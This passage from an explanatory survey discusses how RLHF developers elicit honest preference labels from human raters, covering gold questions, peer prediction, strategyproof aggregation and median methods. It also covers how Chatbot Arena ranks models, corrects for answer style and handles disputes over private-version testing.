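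The second requirement rules out instructed attention checks, which are common in surveys and tell people which option to select. Someone who skims for that instruction can pass without reading anything else. Using very few gold questions is also risky, since workers can learn to spot them. Liu and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred.

A reward model can help find suitable questions cheaply. It scores every pair, and human experts can then review the pairs where it is most confident. On most of the six data sets tested, the model matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time among its most confident 10% of pairs.

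This selects easy questions, which test attention better than knowledge. It could also select questions whose gold answer is a shared mistake. Bai and colleagues' reward model was most confidently wrong about polished answers with false content, and a gold question of that sort would penalise the raters who noticed the error. Gold questions about facts therefore need expert review.

The method was tested on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person saw nine pairs of chatbot responses to risky requests, such as how to smuggle weapons, and chose the safer response in each. Seven pairs were ordinary and two were checks. The checks were gold questions chosen by the reward model for 45 of the people. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response. Everyone received the same base payment, plus a bonus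 of half that amount if they got both checks right.

| Type of check | Accuracy on ordinary pairs: passed both checks | Accuracy on ordinary pairs: failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Gold questions separated better raters from worse ones more clearly, as the theory predicts, but the advantage of about four percentage points could easily be due to chance. Each group of 45 gave 315 answers on ordinary pairs, and the standard error of the advantage is at least five points.

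The experiment also can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because both groups had the same one. Liu and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Harris in which rewards based on gold questions improved workers' accuracy. That is more direct evidence for bonuses, though those workers were doing human resources tasks rather than comparing chatbot responses.

### Payment without known answers

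Gold questions require someone who already knows the answers. *Peer prediction* needs no known answers because it pays each rater according to how their report relates to another rater's. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced the method.

Paying raters simply for agreeing with each other doesn't work. Suppose two raters separately look for harmful advice in the same chatbot answer. Careful raters find some in 20% of answers, but it is easy to miss. When one rater finds it, the other does so only 40% of the time. When one finds nothing, the other finds something 15% of the time. A rater who has found harmful advice would earn more by reporting "harmless", which matches an honest report from the other rater 60% of the time.

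Miller and colleagues instead treat each report as a forecast of the other rater's report. Here, reporting "harmful" counts as forecasting a 40% chance that the other rater reports "harmful", and reporting "harmless" counts as forecasting a 15% chance of that. The developer then pays for the forecast's accuracy using a proper scoring rule, such as 1 minus the squared error. If the other rater is honest, a rater who has found harmful advice expects 0.76 for reporting it and 0.70 for hiding it. A rater who has found nothing expects 0.87 for saying so and 0.81 for a false alarm. Honesty pays best in both cases, so it is a Nash equilibrium for both raters to be honest.

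The developer has to know the 40% and the 15% to set this up. The reward for effort is also small. A rater who reads nothing and always reports "harmless" expects 0.8375 points, and a careful one expects 0.85. Miller and colleagues note that the developer can scale up the payments until effort is worthwhile. If a rater values the effort of reading an answer at five cents, each point has to pay at least \$4. The developer can subtract a fixed sum to keep average pay reasonable.

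A more serious problem is that if both raters always report "harmless", each earns 0.98, more than they would by reporting honestly. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, describes a similar problem in classes where students grade each other's work. In one experiment, a student could get an accuracy score of 96% by grading every piece of work 80%.

### Subtracting accidental agreement

*Crowdsourced judgement elicitation with endogenous proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) solved this problem by having each rater judge several items. A rater gains a point for agreeing with a peer on an item both judged, and loses a point if their report on a second item matches the peer's report on a third. Because those two items are unrelated, the second comparison measures how often the raters would agree by chance.

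In the example, the average payments are as follows.

| What the two raters do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on different items | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report what they find | 76% | 68% | 0.08 |
| One reports what they find, the other always reports "harmless" | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Both always report "harmless" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both toss coins | 50% | 50% | 0 |

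A rater who always gives the same answer matches the peer equally often on the same item and on different ones, so the gain from the first kind of match and the loss from the second cancel out. If the developer had paid only for agreement on the same item, the two raters who always report "harmless" would have earned the most.

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, adapt this kind of payment to comparisons, with each rater judging only one pair. They assume that if people tend to prefer answer X to answer Y, they are at least as likely to prefer X to a third answer Z as to prefer Y to Z. Under their scheme, a rater who prefers X to Y could gain a point when a second rater prefers X to Z, and lose one when a third rater prefers Y to Z. Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that raters earn more from it than from any other equilibrium in which they all behave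 alike.

### When raters share a shortcut

Subtracting accidental agreement removes the reward for always giving the same answer, but not for following a shared cue. Suppose half the answers are long, and both raters report "harmful" for every long answer without reading it. They agree on the same item 100% of the time and on different items only 50% of the time, so each earns 0.5, more than six times what honest, careful raters earn. They don't need to talk to each other, because people in a hurry may well choose the same shortcut.

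One reply is a family of payments that Kong and Schoenebeck devised and the Stanford chapter describes. These reward a rater for how much information the rater's reports carry about a peer's reports. Distorting one's own judgement can't increase that information, so honesty pays at least as well as any distortion. But this argument only compares ways of reporting the same judgement. Raters could instead report the length of each answer, which they can all see perfectly. Two raters who do this will be paid more than two who report honest but fallible judgements, because each one's reports carry more information about the other's.

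If the peer is honest and length is unrelated to harm, a rater who judges by length earns nothing on average, so nobody gains by being the first to use this shortcut. The danger is greater when many raters already use it, or when length is related to what careful raters find.

The developer could also add gold questions on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, but peer payments may then do more harm than good. The pay at stake on gold questions has to outweigh the effort that the shortcut saves and, if there are peer payments, also the extra 0.42 points per item that raters earn by all using it. A developer with enough good gold questions may therefore do better to base pay on those alone. According to the Stanford chapter, gold questions and simple measures of agreement are also more practical for RLHF, partly because raters may not understand a complicated payment rule well enough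 to respond to it.

### The expert who disagrees

Paying for agreement can also discourage the one report the developer most needs. Suppose that in the child's medicine example, the pharmacist's four colleagues each have a 60% chance of choosing the polished but wrong answer B. If pay depends on matching a randomly chosen colleague, the pharmacist has a 40% chance of being paid for choosing A and a 60% chance for choosing B. Subtracting accidental agreement lowers both figures equally, so B still pays better.

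If the pharmacist gives in, the chance that the majority picks the correct dose falls from 52% to 18%. The developer would also see more agreement and might conclude that the labels had improved. Dismissing raters who often disagree with the others creates the same incentive, even when there is no bonus.

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes paying people more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted, so A can score well even if most people choose B. Prelec shows that honest answers maximise the expected score even for people who believe they are in the minority.

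Like the surprisingly popular rule, this method depends on raters' beliefs about each other. The pharmacist's correct answer would score badly if fewer people chose it than the group had expected. When the developer knows some of the correct doses, gold questions reward a pharmacist's knowledge more reliably, because pay doesn't depend on what other raters think.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

Pasting a task into a chatbot saves raters more effort than most shortcuts. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. This figure may be a poor guide to preference labelling. People may not admit to using a chatbot, and raters have less reason to use one when they only have to click on one of two answers instead of writing a reply. They could still be tempted to do so when comparing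 two long technical answers. There seem to be no comparable figures for people who rate AI outputs.

The payment schemes above would have trouble catching raters who use a chatbot. A chatbot will probably do well on gold questions that a reward model found easy, and it will often give the same verdict when a pair is repeated. Raters who use the same chatbot will also agree with each other much more often than chance, so peer prediction could pay them more than raters who read the outputs themselves.

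If raters all use the same chatbot, each label might become more accurate while the majority vote becomes less accurate. Five independent raters who are each right 70% of the time reach 83.7% by majority vote. If all five instead paste the question into a chatbot that is right 80% of the time and gives them all the same answer, the majority is right only 80% of the time. The developer has also paid five people for an answer it could have got directly from the chatbot.

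Gold questions could help if the developer chose ones that careful people answer correctly and popular chatbots get wrong. Such questions are harder to find than ones on which a reward model is confident, and the developer would need to replace them as chatbots improve.

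## Labellers who want a particular policy

Gold questions and peer payments suit raters who don't care which answer wins. But some raters want the trained policy to behave in a particular way, and unlike jurors with a shared goal, they may want different things from it. Such a rater may work carefully and still misreport her preferences, because exaggerating them can pull the policy towards what she wants.

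Suppose a developer is choosing between two policies for a chatbot that answers health questions. Policy A gives 0.5 units of practical advice and 0.5 units of risk warnings. Policy B gives 0.75 units of advice and no warnings. One rater cares only about advice and the other only about warnings, and each values a unit of what they care about at one point. The developer estimates both raters' scores and picks the policy with the higher average.

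| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater's true score | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Second rater's true score | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average of the true scores | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| First rater's score if she triples it | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| Average with the tripled score | 1.00 | 1.125 |

A wins if both raters are honest, but B wins if the first rater triples her scores. This raises her satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the true average from 0.5 to 0.375.

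The policies and preferences in this example come from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's version, the first rater pretends to dislike warnings, which lowers her reported score for A to 0 and also makes B win. The paper shows that a similar lie works against a method that picks the policy with the best result for its least satisfied rater.

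RLHF raters choose between answers instead of scoring them, but they can still exaggerate their preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater whose true scores for two kinds of answer differ by 0.25 points picks the kind she prefers 56% of the time. She can make the difference look three times as large by picking it 68% of the time.

### What a strategyproof method must give up

Kleine Buening and colleagues model each rater as having a private reward function, a weighted sum of an answer's features. Each rater judges a fixed set of pairs, and the training method turns everyone's choices into one policy. A rater may choose as if she had different weights. The method is strategyproof if she can never get a policy she likes better by doing so, whatever the other raters choose. The developer wants the policy with the highest average satisfaction.

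A single dishonest rater can badly distort the result of a method that averages estimated scores. Suppose nine raters each give one point to a policy with accurate answers. The tenth prefers a policy that mentions a certain product slightly more often and also uses many emoji, which none of the raters care about. If she claims to love emoji and the method estimates her score for that policy at more than nine, it wins, although it is worth almost nothing even to her. This works only if the other raters' preferences are mild compared with the strongest preference the method will accept.

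Voting theorists have known since the 1970s that the problem goes beyond averaging. The *Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* concerns rules that pick a winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If voters may rank the candidates in any order and at least three candidates can win, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, which always picks the favourite of one particular voter.

Under majority rule with two candidates, voters who know which one they prefer can't gain by misreporting it, but with a third candidate, misreporting can pay off. In the earlier example, 55 raters ranked three answers A, B, C and 45 ranked them B, C, A, so B won the Borda count by 145 points to 110. If 36 of A's supporters falsely rank B last, B drops to 109 points and A wins, which in this case is the result most raters prefer. A reward model fitted to these rankings would also put A first, since its scores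 follow the Borda order.

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem to RLHF by giving each candidate its own feature, so that raters' weights can express any ranking. Any RLHF method then works as a voting rule, which is strategyproof if the method is. A strategyproof method must therefore follow one fixed rater or choose only between two fixed candidates.

A method that follows one rater, or that chooses only between two fixed candidates, can give a very poor result. Suppose there are five raters and the method follows the first, who values candidate X at 1 and candidate Y at 0.99. If the other four value X at 0 and Y at 1, the method picks X, whose average value is 0.2, although Y's is almost 1. With the second kind of method, the raters may value neither of the two candidates.

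Choosing the dictator at random doesn't help in the worst case. Five raters might each have a different favourite that is worthless to the other four, but share a second choice worth 0.99 to each of them. A randomly chosen dictator would still pick their own favourite, which has an average value of about 0.2 across the five raters.

For $k$ raters, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most

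$$\frac{1}{k}$$

of the best possible average satisfaction. That is 20% with five raters and 2% with fifty. More comparisons don't help, because the problem remains even if the method learns the reported preferences perfectly.

The bound assumes that raters may have any preferences, that honesty must be each rater's best strategy whatever the others do, and that the developer can't use payments. It describes the worst set of preferences, which may be rare. A standard method in economics makes honesty the best strategy by charging each participant for the loss her report causes the others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work that adapts this method to combining several reward models. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical and look for a method without them.

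### Why a median resists exaggeration

One method of combining raters' preferences limits the kinds of policy that raters can disagree over, and uses the median instead of the average. Suppose five raters give warnings weights of −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The average and the median are both 0.3. If the first rater reports −5 instead of −0.2, the average falls to −0.66, which would make the chatbot drop its warnings, but the median is still 0.3. A rater whose weight differs from the median can move it only by reporting a weight on the other side of it, which moves it away from what she wants.

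The method has five steps.

1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each rater's comparisons.
2. Around each rater's estimate, mark out a confidence set, which contains all the weights that are reasonably compatible with her choices.
3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's confidence set and take the median for each feature. Do this for every possible combination of picks.
4. Score each policy by the lowest value that any of these medians gives it.
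5. Choose the policy with the highest such score.

Steps 4 and 5 make the method pessimistic, since it prefers a policy that does reasonably well under every plausible reading of the data.

The guarantee requires that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently, anywhere within a range. The best policy then maximizes every feature with a positive weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. Only the sign of each median matters, so with an odd number of raters and perfect data, the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

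When features come in bundles, as in policies A and B, exaggeration can pay even under a median. Suppose three raters have these weights.

| Rater | Advice | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Third | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0.8 |

With the medians, A scores 0.90 points and B scores 0.75, so A wins, although the first rater slightly prefers B. If she reports 3.0 for advice, the median for advice becomes 2.0, and B wins by 1.5 to 1.4. Real chatbots often face trade-offs like this, where giving more advice means giving fewer warnings, so the independence requirement is strong.

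Even when the requirement holds, the method is only *approximately* strategyproof, meaning a rater can gain at most a small amount by misreporting. The remaining incentive to misreport comes from uncertainty. If a rater likes warnings only slightly, her confidence set may include negative weights, and the method may treat her as opposing warnings. Exaggerating makes her true position clearer. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that such exaggeration doesn't worsen their guarantee for the average rater.

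With high probability, the most a rater can gain is proportional to

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

leaving out logarithms, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit. The factor $\kappa$ is smaller when the rater's pairs tell the developer more about everything a policy might do. It isn't enough for the pairs to cover the best policy, because a lie could lead to a quite different one.

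Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that the chosen policy falls short of the best average satisfaction by at most the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$, where $k$ is the number of raters, so it shrinks as raters join. The second is proportional to $k\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons from each rater, so it grows as raters join. If the panel doubles, each rater must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant.

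The first term relies on the median and the average getting closer as the panel grows. They do if opinion is spread evenly around its average, but they may not otherwise. Suppose six of ten raters mildly dislike warnings, with a weight of −0.1, and four strongly want them, with a weight of 1. The average is 0.34 and the median is −0.1, so the method would drop the warnings. Adding more raters in the same proportions wouldn't change either figure. The method's insensitivity to strong opinions protects it from liars, but also makes it ignore a sincere minority.

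All this evidence is mathematical. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test the method on human raters, so it's unknown how many comparisons it would need in practice. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) takes another approach that also accepts a weaker guarantee. It assumes that each group of raters cares only about how often the policy gives the group's favourite answer. Groups then do best to name their true favourite first, and they can gain only a limited amount by misreporting the rest.

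### When labels show only the direction of a preference

Ordinary RLHF pools raters' labels and counts each label once, without separately estimating how strongly each rater feels. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues show that pooling labels this way can make RLHF strategyproof.

*Voting by issues* treats each choice between two answers that the chatbot will face in use as a separate issue. Raters report only which side of each issue they favour, and more support for a side never lowers its chance of winning. A rater's total satisfaction is the sum of their satisfaction on each issue, and a false vote on one issue doesn't affect the outcome of any other, so raters always do best by voting honestly.

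Wojtowicz and colleagues then prove that a model trained on pooled labels satisfies each person, on average, exactly as much as a lottery would. For each choice, the lottery draws one of the raters who label choices of that kind and follows her label. If raters always pick the answer they prefer, their labels show which answer they prefer but not how strongly. In that case, the lottery is a form of voting by issues, and RLHF is strategyproof. If each rater also has the same share of the labels on every issue, RLHF is equivalent to a random dictatorship.

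Raters who hesitate can still exaggerate their preferences somewhat. In the first example, honest labels would favour B's kind of answer 56% of the time from one rater and 38% from the other, or 47% when pooled. If the first rater always picks B's kind, the pooled figure rises to 69%. If the second rater also exaggerates, by always picking A's kind, the labels split evenly and neither rater can shift them further. This hardly counts as lying, since a developer who asks which answer is better presumably wants the rater's settled preference every time.

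In the Borda example, A's supporters gained by ranking B last, even though their choices showed only direction, because the developer takes the top-scoring answer and a slight change in the scores can replace B with A altogether. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead assume that the model picks each answer with the probability that its fitted scores predict. A's supporters would then see B lose to C more often, and that loss would outweigh their gains elsewhere. The theorem of Wojtowicz and colleagues also requires the same mix of choices in training as in use, and preferences that are weighted sums of known features.

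The two results apply to different situations. Kleine Buening and colleagues study methods that use noisy choices to estimate how strongly each rater feels and then pick the best policy, which rewards exaggeration. Wojtowicz and colleagues study how to combine the preferences that raters report, without the estimation step. In their analysis, RLHF resists manipulation because it discards the strength of preferences and leaves some of the outcome to chance. Real training pushes the policy towards high scores, so it probably falls between these two situations.

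Ignoring how strongly raters feel lowers their average satisfaction here too. In the panel of ten, average satisfaction would be highest if the chatbot always gave warnings. Under the lottery it gives them 40% of the time, and under a majority vote it never does. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the proportional loss from a random dictatorship has no upper limit, and that it is worst when a small group cares a great deal and the majority cares a little.

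They then calculated the loss using real preferences about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people. In all four datasets, a random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible satisfaction, because no small group with very strong preferences opposed a large, indifferent one. In the chatbot data, RLHF, the random dictatorship and even the policy with the highest average satisfaction left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The calculations assumed that people's recorded choices were sincere, so they show how much satisfaction would be lost by using a strategyproof method, but not whether anyone would have misreported their preferences.

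### Learning whom to trust over many rounds

A developer who collects labels repeatedly can also give more weight to raters who have proved accurate. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, combine raters' reports in a weighted average and adjust the weights from round to round. Raters want influence over later rounds, and the adjustment is designed to make honest reporting the best way to get it.

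In a simple scheme of this kind, each rater states the probability that the first of two answers is better. Once the developer learns which answer was better, it multiplies her weight by 1 minus half her squared error. Suppose she believes the probability is 70%. Her expected squared error is 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she exaggerates to 100%. After twenty such rounds, an honest rater's expected weight would be about 2.8 times that of an exaggerator.

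*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) sets two goals for such methods. A rater should gain more influence or payment over all the rounds by being honest, and the method's *regret*, its average loss per round compared with a benchmark, should approach zero as the rounds continue.

This approach suits questions of fact, such as the dose of a medicine, if the right answer emerges later. It works less well when raters want different things, because later evidence cannot show which of them was accurate. Kleine Buening and colleagues also point out that Hao and Duan's raters try to influence the estimated scores, whereas real raters would care about the resulting policy. A rater with one strong interest might report honestly on everything else, build up a large weight and use it when her issue comes up.

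### How much one rater could do

To steer a policy, a rater needs a reason to care about it, some idea of how the developer uses the labels, and enough weight to change the result. Paid contractors usually lack the first two.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) recommends showing raters how the current model behaves, for instance by alternating between labelling and training, to improve their labels. The paper notes that this may also show raters how their preferences affect what the model learns. That could help honest raters give more useful labels, but it could also help strategic raters steer the model toward the policy they want.

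A single rater has a small but not negligible influence. The 20 or so main workers on Anthropic's 2022 assistant each supplied roughly 4% of its data on average. Suppose the labels on some feature, including one such worker's own, would otherwise split evenly. If she favours the feature every time, the split becomes 52–48, which raises the feature's fitted score by only about 0.08 points. That matters only when the choice is already close. Her share could be much larger on a rare topic that only a few raters saw. Five such workers acting together would supply a fifth of all the labels.

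There seems to be no documented case of paid raters misreporting their preferences to steer a language model. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a hypothetical case, in which raters amplify biases that favour their own views. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa et al., 2025) found substantial noise in Anthropic's published preference data, and removing the labels that its method flagged as wrong improved the models trained in the study. Inattention, unclear instructions and honest mistakes also produce wrong labels, so the noise isn't evidence of manipulation.

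The threat is probably greater when a developer invites the public or interested organisations to decide how a chatbot should behave, because those participants care about the result and the developer may have to explain the voting rule to earn their trust. Volunteers who vote on public leaderboards may also have favourites. A developer could test its method beforehand by having a computer search for misreports that benefit the person making them. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that weak searches in research on automated auctions have missed such misreports and made the auctions look safer than they were.

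### Telling a lie from a disagreement

Labels alone can't show whether a rater is lying. In the version of the first example by Kleine Buening and colleagues, the rater who values advice pretends to dislike warnings, and B wrongly wins. A rater who sincerely disliked warnings just as much would give the same labels, but B would then be the right choice, because its true average would be 0.375 against 0.25 for A.

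A developer who dismisses raters with unusual preferences will lose sincere ones along with any liars. Asking the same question again won't separate them either, since both can answer consistently. Gold questions can expose a false report about a fact, but they can't show how much someone really minds a page of warnings.

If a developer limits each rater's influence, it doesn't have to judge anyone's motives. But a median or majority vote discounts a pharmacist's lone objection to a dangerous dose just as it would an exaggerated rating. In such cases, the developer would do better to ask the pharmacist for a reason that someone else can check.

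## Chatbot Arena: choosing models by volunteers' votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can compare chatbots for free. Its leaderboard ranks whole models by visitors' votes. Nobody recruits, trains or pays these raters, and some of them may want a particular model to win. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company, LMArena, which changed its name to Arena in January 2026.

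### From votes to ranks

A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two models, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing the better model, declaring a tie or marking both models as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that hiding the names until then stops people from judging a model by its reputation. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that they asked for comparisons rather than scores because it is hard to hold so many people to one standard of grading.

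The site fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes and puts the scores on the scale used for chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one and a lead of 100 means winning 64% of the time. When a model's contests are all close to even, the standard error of its score after $n$ votes is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on the leaderboard, and about 6 after 3,000.

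The site shows some pairs far more often than others because it favours models with high or uncertain scores. Uneven pairing can change which model wins, so the site gives more weight to votes on rarer pairs. A vote on a pair shown a quarter as often counts four times as much. But weighting can't replace votes on pairs the site never shows. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study in which Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons.

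A model's rank also depends on the errors in its rivals' scores, so Arena publishes a *rank spread* beside each rank. The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of rivals whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of rivals whose intervals extend above the bottom of the model's own. If two models have intervals of 1,520–1,534 and 1,513–1,527, and every other model's interval lies below both, each of the two could be first or second.

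On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and 26 ahead of the tenth-place model. If those scores are right, Carbon would beat Argon in 51% of contests and the tenth-place model in 54%. It would take about 9,500 votes on direct contests between Carbon and Argon to distinguish 51% from an even split. The leaderboard is therefore much better at separating good models from mediocre ones than at identifying the best.

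The company's customers include developers it ranks. LMArena (2026) reported more than 5 million monthly users in January and revenue from evaluations sold to AI laboratories and other firms. According to UA.News' *Arena raises \$200 million at a \$3.1 billion valuation*, which cites TechCrunch, annualised revenue was \$100 million by June 2026, and investors including Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures put in another \$200 million in October. Ranking its own customers gives Arena a conflict of interest, but that doesn't show that the rankings favour them. Arena has published its ranking code and some of its data, so outsiders can check part of its work.

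### What volunteers can and can't judge

One advantage volunteers have over hired raters is that they wrote the question. They know what they meant by it, whether an answer addresses it and whether they like the tone. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer. A parent who asks how much fever medicine to give a child can tell which reply is clearer, but probably not which dose is right.

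In 2024, Chiang and colleagues checked samples of 160 votes from contests between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models. They had graduate students at Berkeley judge the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. These experts checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair.

| | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers agreed with the first expert | 72.8% | 73.8% |
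| Volunteers agreed with the second expert | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Experts agreed with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| First expert preferred GPT-4-Turbo | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| Second expert preferred GPT-4-Turbo | 86.9% | 89.4% |
| Volunteers preferred GPT-4-Turbo | 81.2% | 76.3% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. They attribute most of the disagreement between experts to questions with no single right answer, and most of the volunteers' additional disagreement with experts to volunteers making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

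The agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo was so much better than its rivals. If the preference figures leave out ties, as they appear to, someone who always picked GPT-4-Turbo without reading anything would have agreed with each expert more often than the volunteers did. Against Llama-2-13B, the volunteers agreed with the first expert slightly less often than they would have by chance (74.6%), given how often each picked GPT-4-Turbo.

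Even so, the volunteers ranked the models in the same order as the experts. Mistakes unrelated to which model wrote the answer pull the result towards an even split, which shrinks the better model's lead but doesn't reverse it. With enough votes, the leaderboard can still rank the models correctly despite many such mistakes, but extra votes can't average out a mistake that helps the same model every time.

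Surge AI, which sells human labelling and so has a stake in the question, later reached a much less favourable result. It checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer attributed a line to Dorothy that she doesn't say in *The Wizard of Oz*. Coin tosses would produce about 50% disagreement, so taken literally the figure means that the votes contain no information about quality. That is hard to reconcile with a leaderboard that reliably places recent models above those of 2023. The figure also depends on how Surge AI picked the votes and counted ties, and careful people often disagree about two models of nearly equal strength.

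The choice of prompts also matters, because many everyday prompts show little difference between strong models. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using a language model as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in November 2025 the site added a ranking based only on expert-level prompts, about 5.5% of the total, and rankings for eight occupational fields such as medicine. These rankings select difficult questions but not voters who know the answers. In June 2026 the site began to rank models on longer tasks, using signs such as whether people download the files or have to try again. Those signs may reveal errors that a reader would miss, though a parent who follows a chatbot's wrong advice about a dose may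 never report back.

### Length and formatting

Some mistakes favour particular models. In 2024 visitors wondered why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS, which ran the site, reported in *Does style matter?* (2024) that the order changed once its researchers allowed for the length of the answers and their use of markdown, the code that produces headings and lists.

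The method, called *style control*, adds terms for these features to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\Pr(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma\bigl(r_A-r_B+\beta_1z_1+\beta_2z_2+\cdots\bigr).$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the models' scores, and each $z$ is a difference between the two answers, such as how much longer A's answer is, on a standardised scale. The fit estimates the scores and the $\beta$ values together. It can separate their effects because the same model's answers vary in length. A model's score then estimates how it would do if both answers had the same length and formatting.

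LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* also adjusts for emoji and positive tone. It estimates $\beta$ for length at 0.2381, so between equally good models, an answer one unit longer on that scale would win 56% of the time. That advantage equals 41 points, more than the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026. Headings had a much smaller effect, with a $\beta$ of 0.0290. With these adjustments, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

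Style control assumes that extra length doesn't make an answer better. Suppose a model writes longer replies about children's medicines because it asks for the child's weight and explains why the dose depends on it. If parents prefer those replies for that reason, style control wrongly credits the preference to length instead of the model. If they just like long replies, the correction is right. The votes could be identical in both cases. Arena acknowledges that what counts as a distortion is partly a matter of interpretation.

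The correction also assumes that style has the same effect on every question. In August 2025 the site stopped applying it by default to its ranking of models that search the web, because style seemed to affect votes differently there.

The same technique can remove distortions that clearly have nothing to do with quality. From March 2026, the site turned a tenth of its ordinary single-model conversations into contests between two models. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term to correct for each effect. Style control works less well against a confident tone or a plausible falsehood, because counting words and headings doesn't measure either one.

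### Publishing the best of several scores

Before releasing a model, a developer can test several versions on the site under anonymous labels. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that this inflates the published scores. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. Their data covered 2 million votes and 243 models. They found that between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10.

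Testing many versions raises the best score even if the versions are identical. Suppose a developer submits several copies of one model, each scored with its own random error, and publishes only the highest score. Given the standard errors above, that score would exceed the true one on average by this much.

| Copies tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
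| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

A single copy's score is as likely to be too high as too low, but if a developer tests 27 copies and keeps only the best score, that score will probably be too high by chance.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can still benefit from noise by publishing the higher score.

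The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena's simulation gives about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply to the paper, explains that the larger figures mix luck with real differences between versions, and that a benchmark is meant to find the better version.

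A calculation supports this objection. Suppose the true scores of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each version gets 3,000 votes. The version with the highest measured score will appear about 32 points better than the average version, and about 29 of those points will be real. LMArena also points out that it keeps collecting votes after release, which dilutes any early luck. If a developer starts with a 13-point advantage from luck in its first 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes will roughly halve it.

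Luck alone probably adds about 10 points at first. That is too little to make a poor model look good, but more than the 7 points between first and second place in November 2026. A developer that can test only one version is therefore at some disadvantage near the top of the leaderboard.

The real differences between versions raise a separate concern, because they measure how well each version wins votes on this site. If voters like length and cheerfulness, testing 27 versions helps a developer find the one with the longest and most cheerful answers. Meta's first entry for Llama 4 Maverick turned out to be a version customised for human preference, not the one it released to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, added the public version to the site and changed its policies.

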